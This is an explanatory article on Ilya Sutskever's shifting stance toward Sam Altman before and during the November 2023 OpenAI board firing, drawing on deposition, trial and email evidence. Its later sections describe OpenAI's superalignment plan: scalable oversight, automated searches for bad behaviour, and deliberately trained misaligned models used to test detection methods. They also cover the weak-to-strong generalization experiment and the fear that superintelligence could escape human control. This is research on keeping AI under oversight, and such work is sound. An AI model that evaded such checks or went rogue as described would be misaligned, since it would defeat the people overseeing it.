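# Ilya Sutskever's changing position at OpenAI before and during the November 2023 firing of Sam Altman

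## OpenAI's board and Sutskever's place in it before 2023

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2015. He was its chief scientist and one of six members of its board on 17 November 2023, when he and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the decision and signed an employees' letter demanding Altman's return. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back.

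People have explained Sutskever's conduct in three ways. Some say he feared that Altman was paying too little attention to the dangers of the technology, and others say he minded his own shrinking role in the company. Sutskever himself said under oath two years later that he had come to see a consistent pattern of lying in Altman. All three explanations could be true, and they are hard to separate because Sutskever worked for Altman as chief scientist while also overseeing him as a director.

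### Sutskever's career to 2022

Sutskever came from the Soviet Union, spent his formative years in Israel and moved to Canada as a teenager. At the University of Toronto he helped make a breakthrough in neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. He left Google in 2015 to help start OpenAI. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023, in an article carried by the Deccan Herald, that OpenAI had eleven founders. The other founders included Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, later OpenAI's president; and Elon Musk, who pledged $1 billion in donations, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). They set up OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory. Its aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and its stated mission was to make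 AGI benefit everyone.

Altman wanted Sutskever on the board from the start. In November 2015, he wrote to Musk that the two of them and Sutskever would be the directors, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). But OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the California attorney general's office received that August, lists only Altman, Musk and an executive named Chris Clark as directors, so Sutskever joined the board later.

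By then the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise far more than donations had. Sutskever and Brockman proposed giving Musk 51.2 percent of the equity, with about 11 percent each for themselves and Altman. Musk also wanted control, and in September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent a joint email to him and Altman. They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They told Altman that they had not been able to "fully trust your judgements", that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons kept changing. They also asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

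This email shows that Sutskever was worrying about who would hold power over AGI, and about Altman in particular, long before the events of 2023. It is a limited precedent for the firing, however. It questioned Altman's motives and shifting explanations but did not accuse him of lying, and Brockman, who also signed it, quit in protest when the board dismissed Altman six years later. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who later sat on OpenAI's board, reported to Musk that Altman had in turn lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, had found their messages "childish at times", and was planning ten days away to think about whether he wanted to keep working with them. The three continued to work together, but Musk left, giving up his board seat in February 2018.

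His early views on safety are harder to classify. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, complained to Musk that publishing AI openly was dangerous. Sutskever replied to Musk and Altman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a 2022 text message in which Sutskever complained that OpenAI was treating open-source releases as a "side show" and was not going far enough to "really hurt" Stability AI, a competitor that gave its models away. These messages don't quite fit some later press accounts, which describe him as a cautious scientist held back by a commercial boss. But his caution and his competitiveness were easier to reconcile at OpenAI than they might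 have been elsewhere. As the *Times* described it, the founders thought the technology was dangerous and thought they were the right people to build it because they understood the danger, a view that makes beating competitors part of safety.

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and, like Sutskever, one of Altman's senior executives. Jakub Pachocki was a researcher who helped oversee GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT. He ranked below Sutskever until the autumn of 2023.

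### How four directors could dismiss the chief executive

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for its research. Investors and employees could earn returns from it up to a cap, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit stayed in control. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* traces the chain as it stood in September 2025: the board governed the nonprofit, the nonprofit owned a holding entity, and that entity controlled the business. (OpenAI has since reorganized again, with a foundation at the top.)

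Investors had no place in this chain. Microsoft had put in about $13 billion by late 2023 but had no seat on the board. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* attributes this to the nonprofit's freedom to follow its mission without giving large backers a say. The directors also did not owe investors the usual duties. The terms that Altman sent to Musk in 2018 stated that the directors' legal duties ran "exclusively to the Nonprofit". A director who thought the chief executive was bad for the mission could therefore vote to remove him even if Microsoft lost a large amount of money as a result.

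When OpenAI set up the subsidiary, it also announced that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at one time, and that directors with a stake could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Sutskever held a large stake, but the rule evidently did not keep him from voting on who should be chief executive.

OpenAI adopted its bylaws in January 2016 and attached them to its California registration. Under these bylaws, officers served "at the pleasure of the Board", which could remove any of them "with or without cause". A valid meeting needed a majority of the directors in office, and a decision needed a majority of those present. Only the board could elect or remove directors.

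Now apply this to the board of 2023, which a run of departures had reduced to six. Three were executives: Altman, Brockman, who chaired the board, and Sutskever. The other three did not work at OpenAI:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology
- Tasha McCauley, an adjunct senior management scientist at the Rand Corporation, a research institute

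With six directors, the board needed four present for a valid meeting, and four votes to act if all six attended. So the three independent directors could not hold a valid meeting or outvote the three executives by themselves. They needed an executive to join them, which in practice meant Sutskever, since the other two were Altman and Brockman.

With Sutskever's vote, they needed nobody else's. Under the original bylaws, four of the six directors could remove the other two by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. The board could also dismiss an officer in writing if every director agreed, and once the other two were removed, the remaining four would be the whole board. The directors had the power to amend these bylaws, and the version in force in 2023 may have differed in its details, but four directors would still outvote two under any ordinary majority rule.

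Under the same document, Sutskever was both Altman's subordinate and one of the directors overseeing him. The chief executive was to "supervise, direct, and control" the business and the other officers, subject to the board, so Altman could decide whom Sutskever managed, which projects got resources and who else received a senior title. Both men were directors, so Sutskever could vote on whether Altman kept his job, and Altman could vote on whether Sutskever kept his board seat. If Sutskever had tried to remove Altman and failed, he would still have been working for him, and Altman would still have had a vote on his seat. The independent directors' livelihoods were not at comparable risk.

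They also knew much less about Altman. Sutskever dealt with Altman as a colleague, but he testified that in 2023 he did not interact often with Toner or McCauley, and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. The directors best placed to judge Altman impartially therefore depended heavily on executives for information about him. Those executives worked under Altman and had their careers to consider. Apart from Altman's ally Brockman, Sutskever was the only one of them who could both report a concern and vote on it.

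### The evidence and who has a stake in it

Much of what Sutskever has said about these events comes from a deposition, which is sworn questioning by lawyers before a trial. He was deposed on 1 October 2025 in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. Only parts of the deposition are public, and one widely read version of the transcript omits pages 133 to 165 and 170 to 299. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands more pages of evidence, including partial depositions of Altman, Brockman, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Heath reviewed them and published more of Sutskever's answers, including one about why he changed his mind.

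Sutskever has interests of his own. He still owned part of OpenAI when he testified, a stake he later put at about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). He also runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, which he founded in 2024. OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, too. When Musk's lawyer asked who was covering the fees, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to answer, then withdrew the objection. Sutskever said he had received no bills and was not sure who was paying, but thought it was probably OpenAI because he did not know who else it would be. He added that nobody at OpenAI had told him to hire these lawyers and that he had not discussed the case with anyone there.

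OpenAI's payment of Sutskever's legal costs is less suspicious than it sounds, since its 2016 bylaws allowed it to cover those costs for former directors involved in a case because of that role, even as witnesses. Still, with billions of dollars in OpenAI and the company paying his lawyers, he had good reason to avoid testimony that would hurt Altman. He nevertheless confirmed the central point, that he had believed Altman to be a persistent liar and had wanted him gone. That part of his testimony deserves more credit because it went against his financial interest. His account of his own motives doesn't earn the same credit, because anyone in his place would rather have acted on principle than out of wounded pride, and his stake in OpenAI gave him no reason to say otherwise.

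Sutskever testified again on 11 May 2026, at the trial in Oakland. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) is one of the main accounts of that day. News reports of testimony need careful reading, because much testimony consists of a lawyer reading out a sentence and the witness agreeing. In many of the deposition's exchanges, Sutskever says only "correct". He vouched for those statements under oath, but he did not choose their wording or emphasis.

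The lawyers who questioned Sutskever worked for parties with a great deal at stake. Musk owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI and Altman were defendants. Musk's lawyers asked Sutskever about Altman's dishonesty, while OpenAI's lawyer asked how much of his information was second-hand and whether the board had followed a correct process. The selection of documents is just as partisan. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of picking misleading snippets from Brockman's private journal and offered longer extracts of its own choosing.

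Other witnesses had their own conduct to defend. Toner and McCauley voted for the dismissal and lost their seats after it failed. Murati supplied most of the screenshots that Sutskever passed to the independent directors, then signed the letter asking for Altman's return. She now heads Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, according to Dupré's (2026) account of her video testimony, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*.

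The litigation also revealed an internal Microsoft email about the causes of the dispute. Its advantage is that it was written during the crisis, before anyone was preparing for a trial. But Microsoft had no director on the board, so its account is secondhand. It also wanted to protect its investment, and it later became a defendant.

Much of what people believe about Sutskever's motives comes from press reports in November 2023, which relied on few sources. The *Times* attributed his worry about safety to three unnamed people familiar with his thinking, and his resentment of a diminished role to two of those same three. It could not reach Sutskever. The sources may have been right, but a reader cannot tell whether they were his friends or Altman's. The two explanations should not count as independent findings, because they came from the same few people.

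Two books from 2025 draw on far more interviews. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is based on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, including over 90 current or former OpenAI executives and employees, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (2026). The other book is *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. Hao and Hagey both had a dramatic story to sell and relied on people with reputations to protect.

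At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer read Sutskever two sentences about his state of mind from an article Hagey had published in the *Journal* in March 2025. Sutskever had not spoken to her for the article and did not know who had. He confirmed the sentence that described him as waiting for a moment when the balance of the board would allow Altman to be replaced. He corrected the other, which was about the reaction he had expected from OpenAI's employees.

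## Late 2022 to summer 2023: doubts about Altman without action

Sutskever thought about removing Altman long before he acted. At his deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked how long he had been planning to propose the removal. He answered "for some time", then said that "planning" was the wrong word because it had not been feasible. When Eddy asked how long he had been considering it, he said "at least a year". Reuters reported that he confirmed at the trial in May 2026 that he had been thinking about it for at least a year before the November 2023 vote.

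A year before the vote was mid-November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sutskever was estimating from memory almost three years later, so he could easily have been off by a couple of weeks. Even so, his doubts probably did not start with the commercial rush that followed ChatGPT, and they are even less likely to have started with Jakub Pachocki's promotion to Sutskever's level in the autumn of 2023. Those events could still have strengthened his doubts or made him more willing to act on them.

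According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #12*, Keach Hagey's *Wall Street Journal* article gives a competing date. It traces Sutskever's search for a way to replace Altman to a dispute over research direction, which Altman had promised both Sutskever and Pachocki they could set. Both accounts could be true if Sutskever had private doubts first and looked for a way to act on them later. If they conflict, the sworn answer should probably count for more, since Hagey had not spoken to Sutskever for the article.

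Sutskever had a reason to prefer the earlier date, because it makes his rivalry with Pachocki look less important. But the answer also had a downside for him. He was admitting, to the lawyer of a company in which he still held a large stake, that he had worked under Altman for a year while considering how to get rid of him. Eddy did not ask what first made him consider it, and Sutskever did not say.

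### Whether he spent the year gathering evidence

Reuters also reported from the trial that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". This is a much stronger claim than that he had considered removing Altman for a year, because gathering evidence for that long implies that he was planning something.

Other news organizations described the same testimony differently. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* said Sutskever had gathered evidence for "months". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, which is close to what he told Eddy. All of these are paraphrases, and Reuters does not quote Sutskever as saying "a year" about the evidence.

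In the deposition, Sutskever described a shorter process. He talked with the independent directors about Altman, and after some of those talks they asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from Adam D'Angelo, though it might have come from all three directors together. He then wrote the 52-page Altman memo, which he sent them in the autumn of 2023. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. If he began collecting material when the directors asked, he cannot have been collecting it for a year.

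The discrepancy most likely arose because the opening of the Reuters story runs together two facts that the story also reports: Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and he prepared a document of evidence at the board's request. He could also have been saving examples before anyone asked for them. He recalled that the request began as a question about whether he had screenshots, which would be natural to ask someone who seemed to have kept some. But he got nearly all of them from Murati, which suggests that he had few of his own. Without a dated note or screenshot that he saved in early 2023, the evidence supports a year of doubt and a much shorter period of compiling.

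### Older complaints about Altman

Some of Sutskever's complaints went back much further than 2022. In a joint email on 20 September 2017, he and Brockman questioned why Altman wanted the chief executive's title. OpenAI (2024) published the email to support its case against Musk, which is a reason for caution, but the court exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has the same passage about Altman, apart from one spelling.

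That passage begins with praise. They told Altman that when the two of them were stuck, "you've always had an answer that turned out to be deep and correct". They then said that their doubts about his judgment came from not understanding his "cost function", a machine learning term for the quantity that training is meant to minimize, by which they meant that they could not work out what he was trying to achieve. They also asked how AGI connected to his political goals.

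Elsewhere in the email they credited Altman with resisting Musk. They admitted that they had been ready to sweep the question of long-term control over AGI "under the rug", while Altman "stood his ground". Their one non-negotiable demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, according to notes that Shivon Zilis had sent Musk three weeks earlier, which appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. So in 2017 Sutskever found Altman hard to read but also saw him as a check on Musk, who worried him more.

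The email is perhaps more useful as evidence of how Sutskever handled doubts about powerful colleagues. He and Brockman wrote that they had kept their concerns to themselves because they were afraid of damaging the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners. They spoke up only when they were about to make a final commitment. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but did not address any of their questions about himself. He also complained to Zilis that Sutskever and Brockman had told the staff too much about the negotiations.

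In 2022 and 2023 Sutskever again kept serious doubts from the person they concerned, and for much longer. One earlier episode, in which he had a co-author, is not enough to establish a habit. An important difference is that in 2017 he eventually put his doubts to Altman directly, whereas in 2023 he took them to the directors who could dismiss Altman.

Another old complaint is closer to the accusations of 2023. It involves Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher who later left with his sister Daniela to start Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. In the Altman memo, under a heading about pitting people against each other, Sutskever wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman had not taken a firm position.

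Eddy asked why Sutskever was blaming Altman for something Amodei had done. Sutskever replied that he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. He did not know exactly what the conditions were, but they seemed unfair to him, and he thought Altman should have refused them outright.

The memo labelled this episode "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". If Amodei had taken over all of research, he would presumably have displaced Sutskever, the chief scientist. That makes it difficult to separate Sutskever's distrust of Altman from concern about his own standing, since the complaint is that Altman would not protect him and Brockman from a rival. The complaint is also about indecision, and does not show that Altman lied to anyone.

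It is also less certain when Sutskever formed this complaint than when the dispute took place. The Amodeis were building Anthropic by 2021, so the episode was at least two years old when he wrote it down. He may have resented it all along, or come to see it as part of a pattern only when he was making the case for Altman's removal. Murati probably influenced how he saw some of this history. She was his source for a neighbouring entry in the memo, which accused Altman of pitting Daniela Amodei against Murati.

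### Conversations with Murati

Murati shared Sutskever's doubts. He testified at the trial that the two of them had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters. He did not say when those conversations began, so his testimony does not independently confirm that his doubts dated from late 2022. It does make it less likely that he came up with his objections in the autumn of 2023 to justify a personal grievance.

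Murati was also concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as she put it in recorded testimony played at the trial (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among*, 2026). According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's article, she also objected that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Sutskever had a very similar complaint about Altman over Amodei, that competing executives could each come away believing Altman was on their side.

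The agreement between Sutskever and Murati is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently, because Sutskever got much of his information from Murati and testified that he "fully believed" it. Murati had no vote on the board, so their conversations could not lead to a dismissal by themselves.

### Waiting for the votes

At the deposition, Eddy asked Sutskever what change in the board he had been waiting for. He answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said a "sequence of rapid departures" had brought this about, though he could not remember who had left.

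Three directors left in 2023. The board began the year with nine members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Zilis, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the former Republican congressman Will Hurd. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructed the membership from tax filings and archived web pages the day after the firing.

Hoffman left first, although the exact date of his departure is unclear. His LinkedIn profile lists it as January, but he announced it in March, citing conflicts with his investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023). Zilis resigned on 23 March. Hurd left on 13 July to run for president.

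Suppose every director attends and a decision needs a simple majority. The table tracks the four directors who eventually dismissed Altman: Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley.

| Period in 2023 | Directors | Votes needed | Could the four remove Altman? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Before Hoffman left | 9 | 5 | No, one vote short |
| After Hoffman left | 8 | 5 | No, one vote short |
| From 23 March, after Zilis left | 7 | 4 | Yes, if all four agreed |
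| From 13 July, after Hurd left | 6 | 4 | Yes, if all four agreed |

Zilis's departure was decisive because it lowered the majority from five votes to four. Under the 2016 bylaws, it also meant that the four directors who later fired Altman could hold a valid meeting without anyone else. Hurd's exit did not reduce the number of votes they needed, but it did weaken Altman's position. If Hurd had stayed and sided with Altman and Brockman, the three would have needed only one more director to win a vote. After he left, Altman and Brockman needed two.

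Sutskever did not name the directors he considered friendly to Altman, so it is unclear how closely this matches his own count. thezvi counts five of the original nine as loyal to Altman, including all three departing directors but not Sutskever. On that count, Altman and his allies had a majority at the start of the year and could have blocked any attempt to remove him. Zilis's loyalty is doubtful, because she was close to Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders. If she had been willing to vote against Altman, the four would have had their fifth vote in January, but Sutskever evidently did not think he could rely on her.

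Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. One extra director could not have blocked it by vote alone, because four votes would still have been a majority on a board of seven. Two would have made a board of eight and left the four a vote short. But a single director could have stopped the firing by persuading one of the four, since all four votes were needed. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) suggests that Hoffman might have had the stature to stop it.

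According to Semafor's unnamed sources, Altman asked Hoffman to leave the board because Hoffman had co-founded a competing company, Inflection AI, and insisted on it even though Hoffman was privately unhappy. Altman later tried to add directors to the board, which then had six members. One new ally would not have protected him, because the four directors who went on to dismiss him would still have been a majority of seven. He needed two, and to elect them he needed the votes of at least two of those four.

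So the vote count explains why Sutskever did nothing in late 2022, but it explains less of his inaction after March 2023. He may not have noticed that the threshold had changed, since he remembered a series of departures rather than a particular one. Even for a bare majority, he would also have needed D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley all to agree. If one of them had refused, he would have been a vote short, and Altman might well have found out.

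The independent directors had some reasons to be receptive. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's article, Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release. He also claimed that the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviewed models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when Toner found that it had approved only one. These grievances concerned what Altman told the people overseeing him, while Sutskever's older complaints were mostly about how Altman managed his executives, so each side had information the other could have used.

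Sutskever showed no public sign of a break with Altman. On 5 June 2023, after Zilis had left the board and before Hurd did, the two men spoke together at Tel Aviv University (photograph in Hetzner and Ivanova 2023). By his own later account, Sutskever had already been considering Altman's removal for more than six months. The appearance is weak evidence of what he privately thought, because sharing a stage with the chief executive is part of a chief scientist's job, but it does show how well he kept his doubts out of view. Directors who saw him mainly at board meetings would have had little reason to guess that he might vote with them to remove Altman.

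## July 2023: the superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, a month after the Tel Aviv appearance, OpenAI announced a team to work on what it called superalignment, or keeping superintelligent AI under human control. Sutskever was to lead the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, while remaining chief scientist and a director. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, a step beyond AGI.

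Sutskever's new role is good evidence that he took the dangers of AI seriously, because he accepted it publicly, months before the firing, and it drew him away from the work that had made him famous. It is much weaker evidence that he thought Altman was the danger, because Altman's company gave him the team and promised it a great deal of computing power.

### Why Sutskever turned to safety

Sutskever had built his reputation by making neural networks more capable. He explained a shift in his priorities in an interview with Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review*, published in October 2023. The Dukakis Institute's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* reproduces Heaven's opening, which described Sutskever as "no longer focusing on building the next generation" of OpenAI's main models. His new priority was to stop a superintelligence from escaping the control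 of the people who built it.

His argument started from an old belief that if a human brain can do something, a large neural network should be able to do something similar, as he told Heaven, according to the translation in Wallstreetcn's *OpenOpenAI's Chief Scientist* (2023). By 2023 he also expected machines to surpass human ability. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with a move that commentators first took for a mistake. He asked Heaven to imagine insight like that in every subject. Such machines, he said, would "see things that we don't see" (Business Today, 2023). *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he thought they could arrive within ten years.

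Sutskever also thought that too few leading machine learning researchers were working on the problem. He described his motive as self-interest, since it was "obviously important" that no superintelligence "anyone builds" should go rogue. This concern applied to any developer and included no complaint about Altman, although Sutskever could hardly have made one in an interview he gave as Altman's chief scientist.

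Sutskever told TIME in 2023 that the human baby was the one known case of a weaker being getting much smarter ones to look after it. He called the process "imprinting" and wanted to reproduce it in AI, so that superhuman systems would care about people as parents care about their children. He thought this had to work before the systems became too clever for anyone to understand.

OpenAI's documents put more weight than Sutskever did on humans steering and controlling AI. An online commentator noted the difference in *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, an annotated transcript of Sven Strohband's interview with him. In the interview, Sutskever discussed control only through a comparison with a nuclear reactor, which its operators must keep from melting down. Making AI care about people is compatible with making it follow their instructions, but an AI that cares about people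 might still refuse those instructions. The safety of an AI that follows instructions depends on who gives them, so someone who put his hopes in that approach would have more reason to worry about the chief executive's character.

Karen Hao's reporting portrays him as more excitable. By the summer of 2023 he was spending half his time on safety, according to her article in *The Atlantic*, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes at length. Hao described him as both "boomer and doomer", someone who expected wonders from AGI but also feared it. That summer he spoke to OpenAI scientists about a bunker they could enter when AGI came, and assured them that using it would be "optional". One researcher told Hao about the remark, and two other people present confirmed it, according to Futurism's *Hunker Down*.

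Sutskever thought the scientists would need the protection of a bunker because governments around the world would badly want such a powerful technology, according to Fortune's (2025) summary of Hao's account. So he feared what people would do to get hold of AGI as well as what AGI might do by itself. He and Brockman had raised a similar concern with Musk in 2017, about who would control AGI.

The same researcher told Hao that Sutskever was one of a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture". This description of his beliefs comes from one colleague, so it is weaker evidence than a remark that three people heard.

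These fears could have made his distrust of Altman more urgent. If Sutskever believed that OpenAI was a few years from a technology that governments would fight over, a chief executive who misled his colleagues would have been a much bigger problem than at an ordinary software company. But Sutskever estimated under oath that he had been considering Altman's removal since about November 2022, well before he made safety his main work. The dates therefore don't support the idea that he turned against Altman because he became frightened of AI in mid-2023.

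### What OpenAI announced

Leike and Sutskever wrote the announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They warned that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and admitted that nobody had a way to control it. They gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems. Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023).

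They argued for a new approach because of a weakness in how OpenAI trained its products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of complicated code, for example, human raters could not reliably judge whether the code was safe to run.

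So the team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human researcher. With enough computing power, OpenAI could run that system on a very large scale and use it to align more capable systems, step by step. People would have to make sure only that the original automated researcher was trustworthy. Leike and Sutskever set out three stages for doing so:

1. Train the system on tasks that are hard for people to judge. Other AI systems would help evaluate its work, an approach known as scalable oversight. The team would also study generalization, here meaning how a model behaves on tasks nobody can supervise after training on tasks that people can.
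2. Check the result. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour, and also for signs of trouble in the network's internal workings.
3. Test the checks themselves. The team would deliberately train misaligned models, then see whether its methods detected them.

One objection to the plan is that it relies on AI to solve the problem of trusting AI. The second and third stages were meant to address this, but a team can plant only the faults it has thought of, and a method that catches those may miss others. Leike and Sutskever did not promise success, and they set a demanding standard for it that included convincing other researchers they had solved the problem.

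Some outside critics thought the project was a fantasy. Heaven cited mocking posts by Abeba Birhane, who worked on AI accountability at Mozilla, and Timnit Gebru, who founded an independent AI research institute.

Leike had been working on much of the plan before Sutskever was involved. His previous alignment team had already made training AI to do alignment research one of its three lines of work, and most of its members moved to the new team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The July announcement added a deadline, a co-founder's full public backing and a specific commitment of computing power.

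That promise was "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Compute means processing power, mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. It mattered more to this plan than to most research because the plan was to replace scarce human researchers with automated ones that run on chips. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount."

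### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its first paper on 14 December 2023, four weeks after the board dismissed Altman. The paper dealt with generalization, which was part of the first stage of the July plan. Nobody could yet watch humans supervise a superhuman system, so the researchers looked for a substitute they could study with the models they had.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger model in place of the superhuman system. They wanted to know whether the large model would copy the small one's mistakes or do better than it. The large model might do better because it had already learned many abilities from its original training on text, and the supervisor might only need to indicate which one to use.

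The researchers trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They trained a large model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do without the supervisor's mistakes. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and differed in training compute by up to a factor of ten million. In the best-known tests, the supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a much earlier OpenAI model, and the student was GPT-4.

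They scored the result as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (perfect-teacher score − supervisor's score)

Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of answers right and the large model gets 90 percent when trained on correct labels, a gap of 30 points. If the large model scores 84 percent when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered 24 of those 30 points, so PGR is 0.8. PGR would be 0 if the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 if it did as well as it does with correct labels.

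The students almost always beat their supervisors, but how much they gained depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR from the weak labels alone | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as student | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers raised it to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Going through models of intermediate size improved it, especially for large students |
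| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the ratings, added about 10 to 20 points |

In ordinary training, the student's only target is the supervisor's label. In the method behind the 80 percent figure, Burns and colleagues added a second target, the student's own answer turned into a firm yes or no. For the largest students, they gradually raised its weight to 75 percent. A student whose answer strongly disagreed with the supervisor's label could then keep that answer instead of learning the supervisor's error.

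A side experiment supports the idea that the large models had more ability than their answers showed. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. Probes trained on correct answers scored 72 percent on average, while fully retraining the model on correct answers gave 82 percent. When the researchers first trained the model on the weak labels and then trained the probe on correct answers, it scored 78 percent. Even flawed supervision had made the right answers easier to find inside the model. But the probe still needed correct answers for its training, which human supervisors of a superhuman system would not have.

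The July plan was to align a modestly capable system, use it to align a stronger one, and repeat. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this by having each model label examples for the next larger one. In chess, this worked better than going straight from the weakest model to the strongest. It brought only small gains on language questions in early tests and did not improve predictions of which answers people prefer.

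The result on the last task is the most worrying, because the method did worst on the task closest to alignment as OpenAI practised it. Companies use models of human preferences to train assistants such as ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new techniques.

They also gave two reasons why even their good results might be too optimistic. A future system trained on huge amounts of human writing may be very good at imitating human errors, whereas their large models had no special practice at imitating small models. The large models had probably seen material like the test questions in their original training, while a superhuman system may have abilities that no human has described in writing. Some of the better figures also relied on the researchers looking at correct answers to decide when to stop training,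 which they called "cheating" and did not present as a usable method.

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) called the method a proof of concept and offered $10 million in grants for outside research. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later tried various ways to improve on the method, but only one, a variant of the confidence method, showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

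*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) worked out some of the theory. It proved limits on how far the student's errors can fall, and traced those limits mainly to the supervisor's quality and the goal the student trains toward. Training for too long makes the student fit its supervisor's mistakes, which Burns and colleagues had also observed. The paper also proved that, for tasks with numerical answers and under certain assumptions, a student can beat its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. The supervisor's quality still matters, though, which is a serious restriction for a plan that starts with human supervisors.

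The paper shows little about how much research Sutskever was doing himself. Ten of its twelve authors are listed as primary authors, and the other two are Leike and Sutskever, who led the team. OpenAI's shorter summary lists Leike as an author and Sutskever only as a contributor. He may have shaped the project in conversation, as heads of research groups often do, but the credits don't suggest that he did much of the work.

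### What happened to the promised computing power

The team received nothing close to 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power in its first ten months, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024). Kahn's *Fortune* article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, appeared in the week after Sutskever and Leike left the company and OpenAI dissolved the team.

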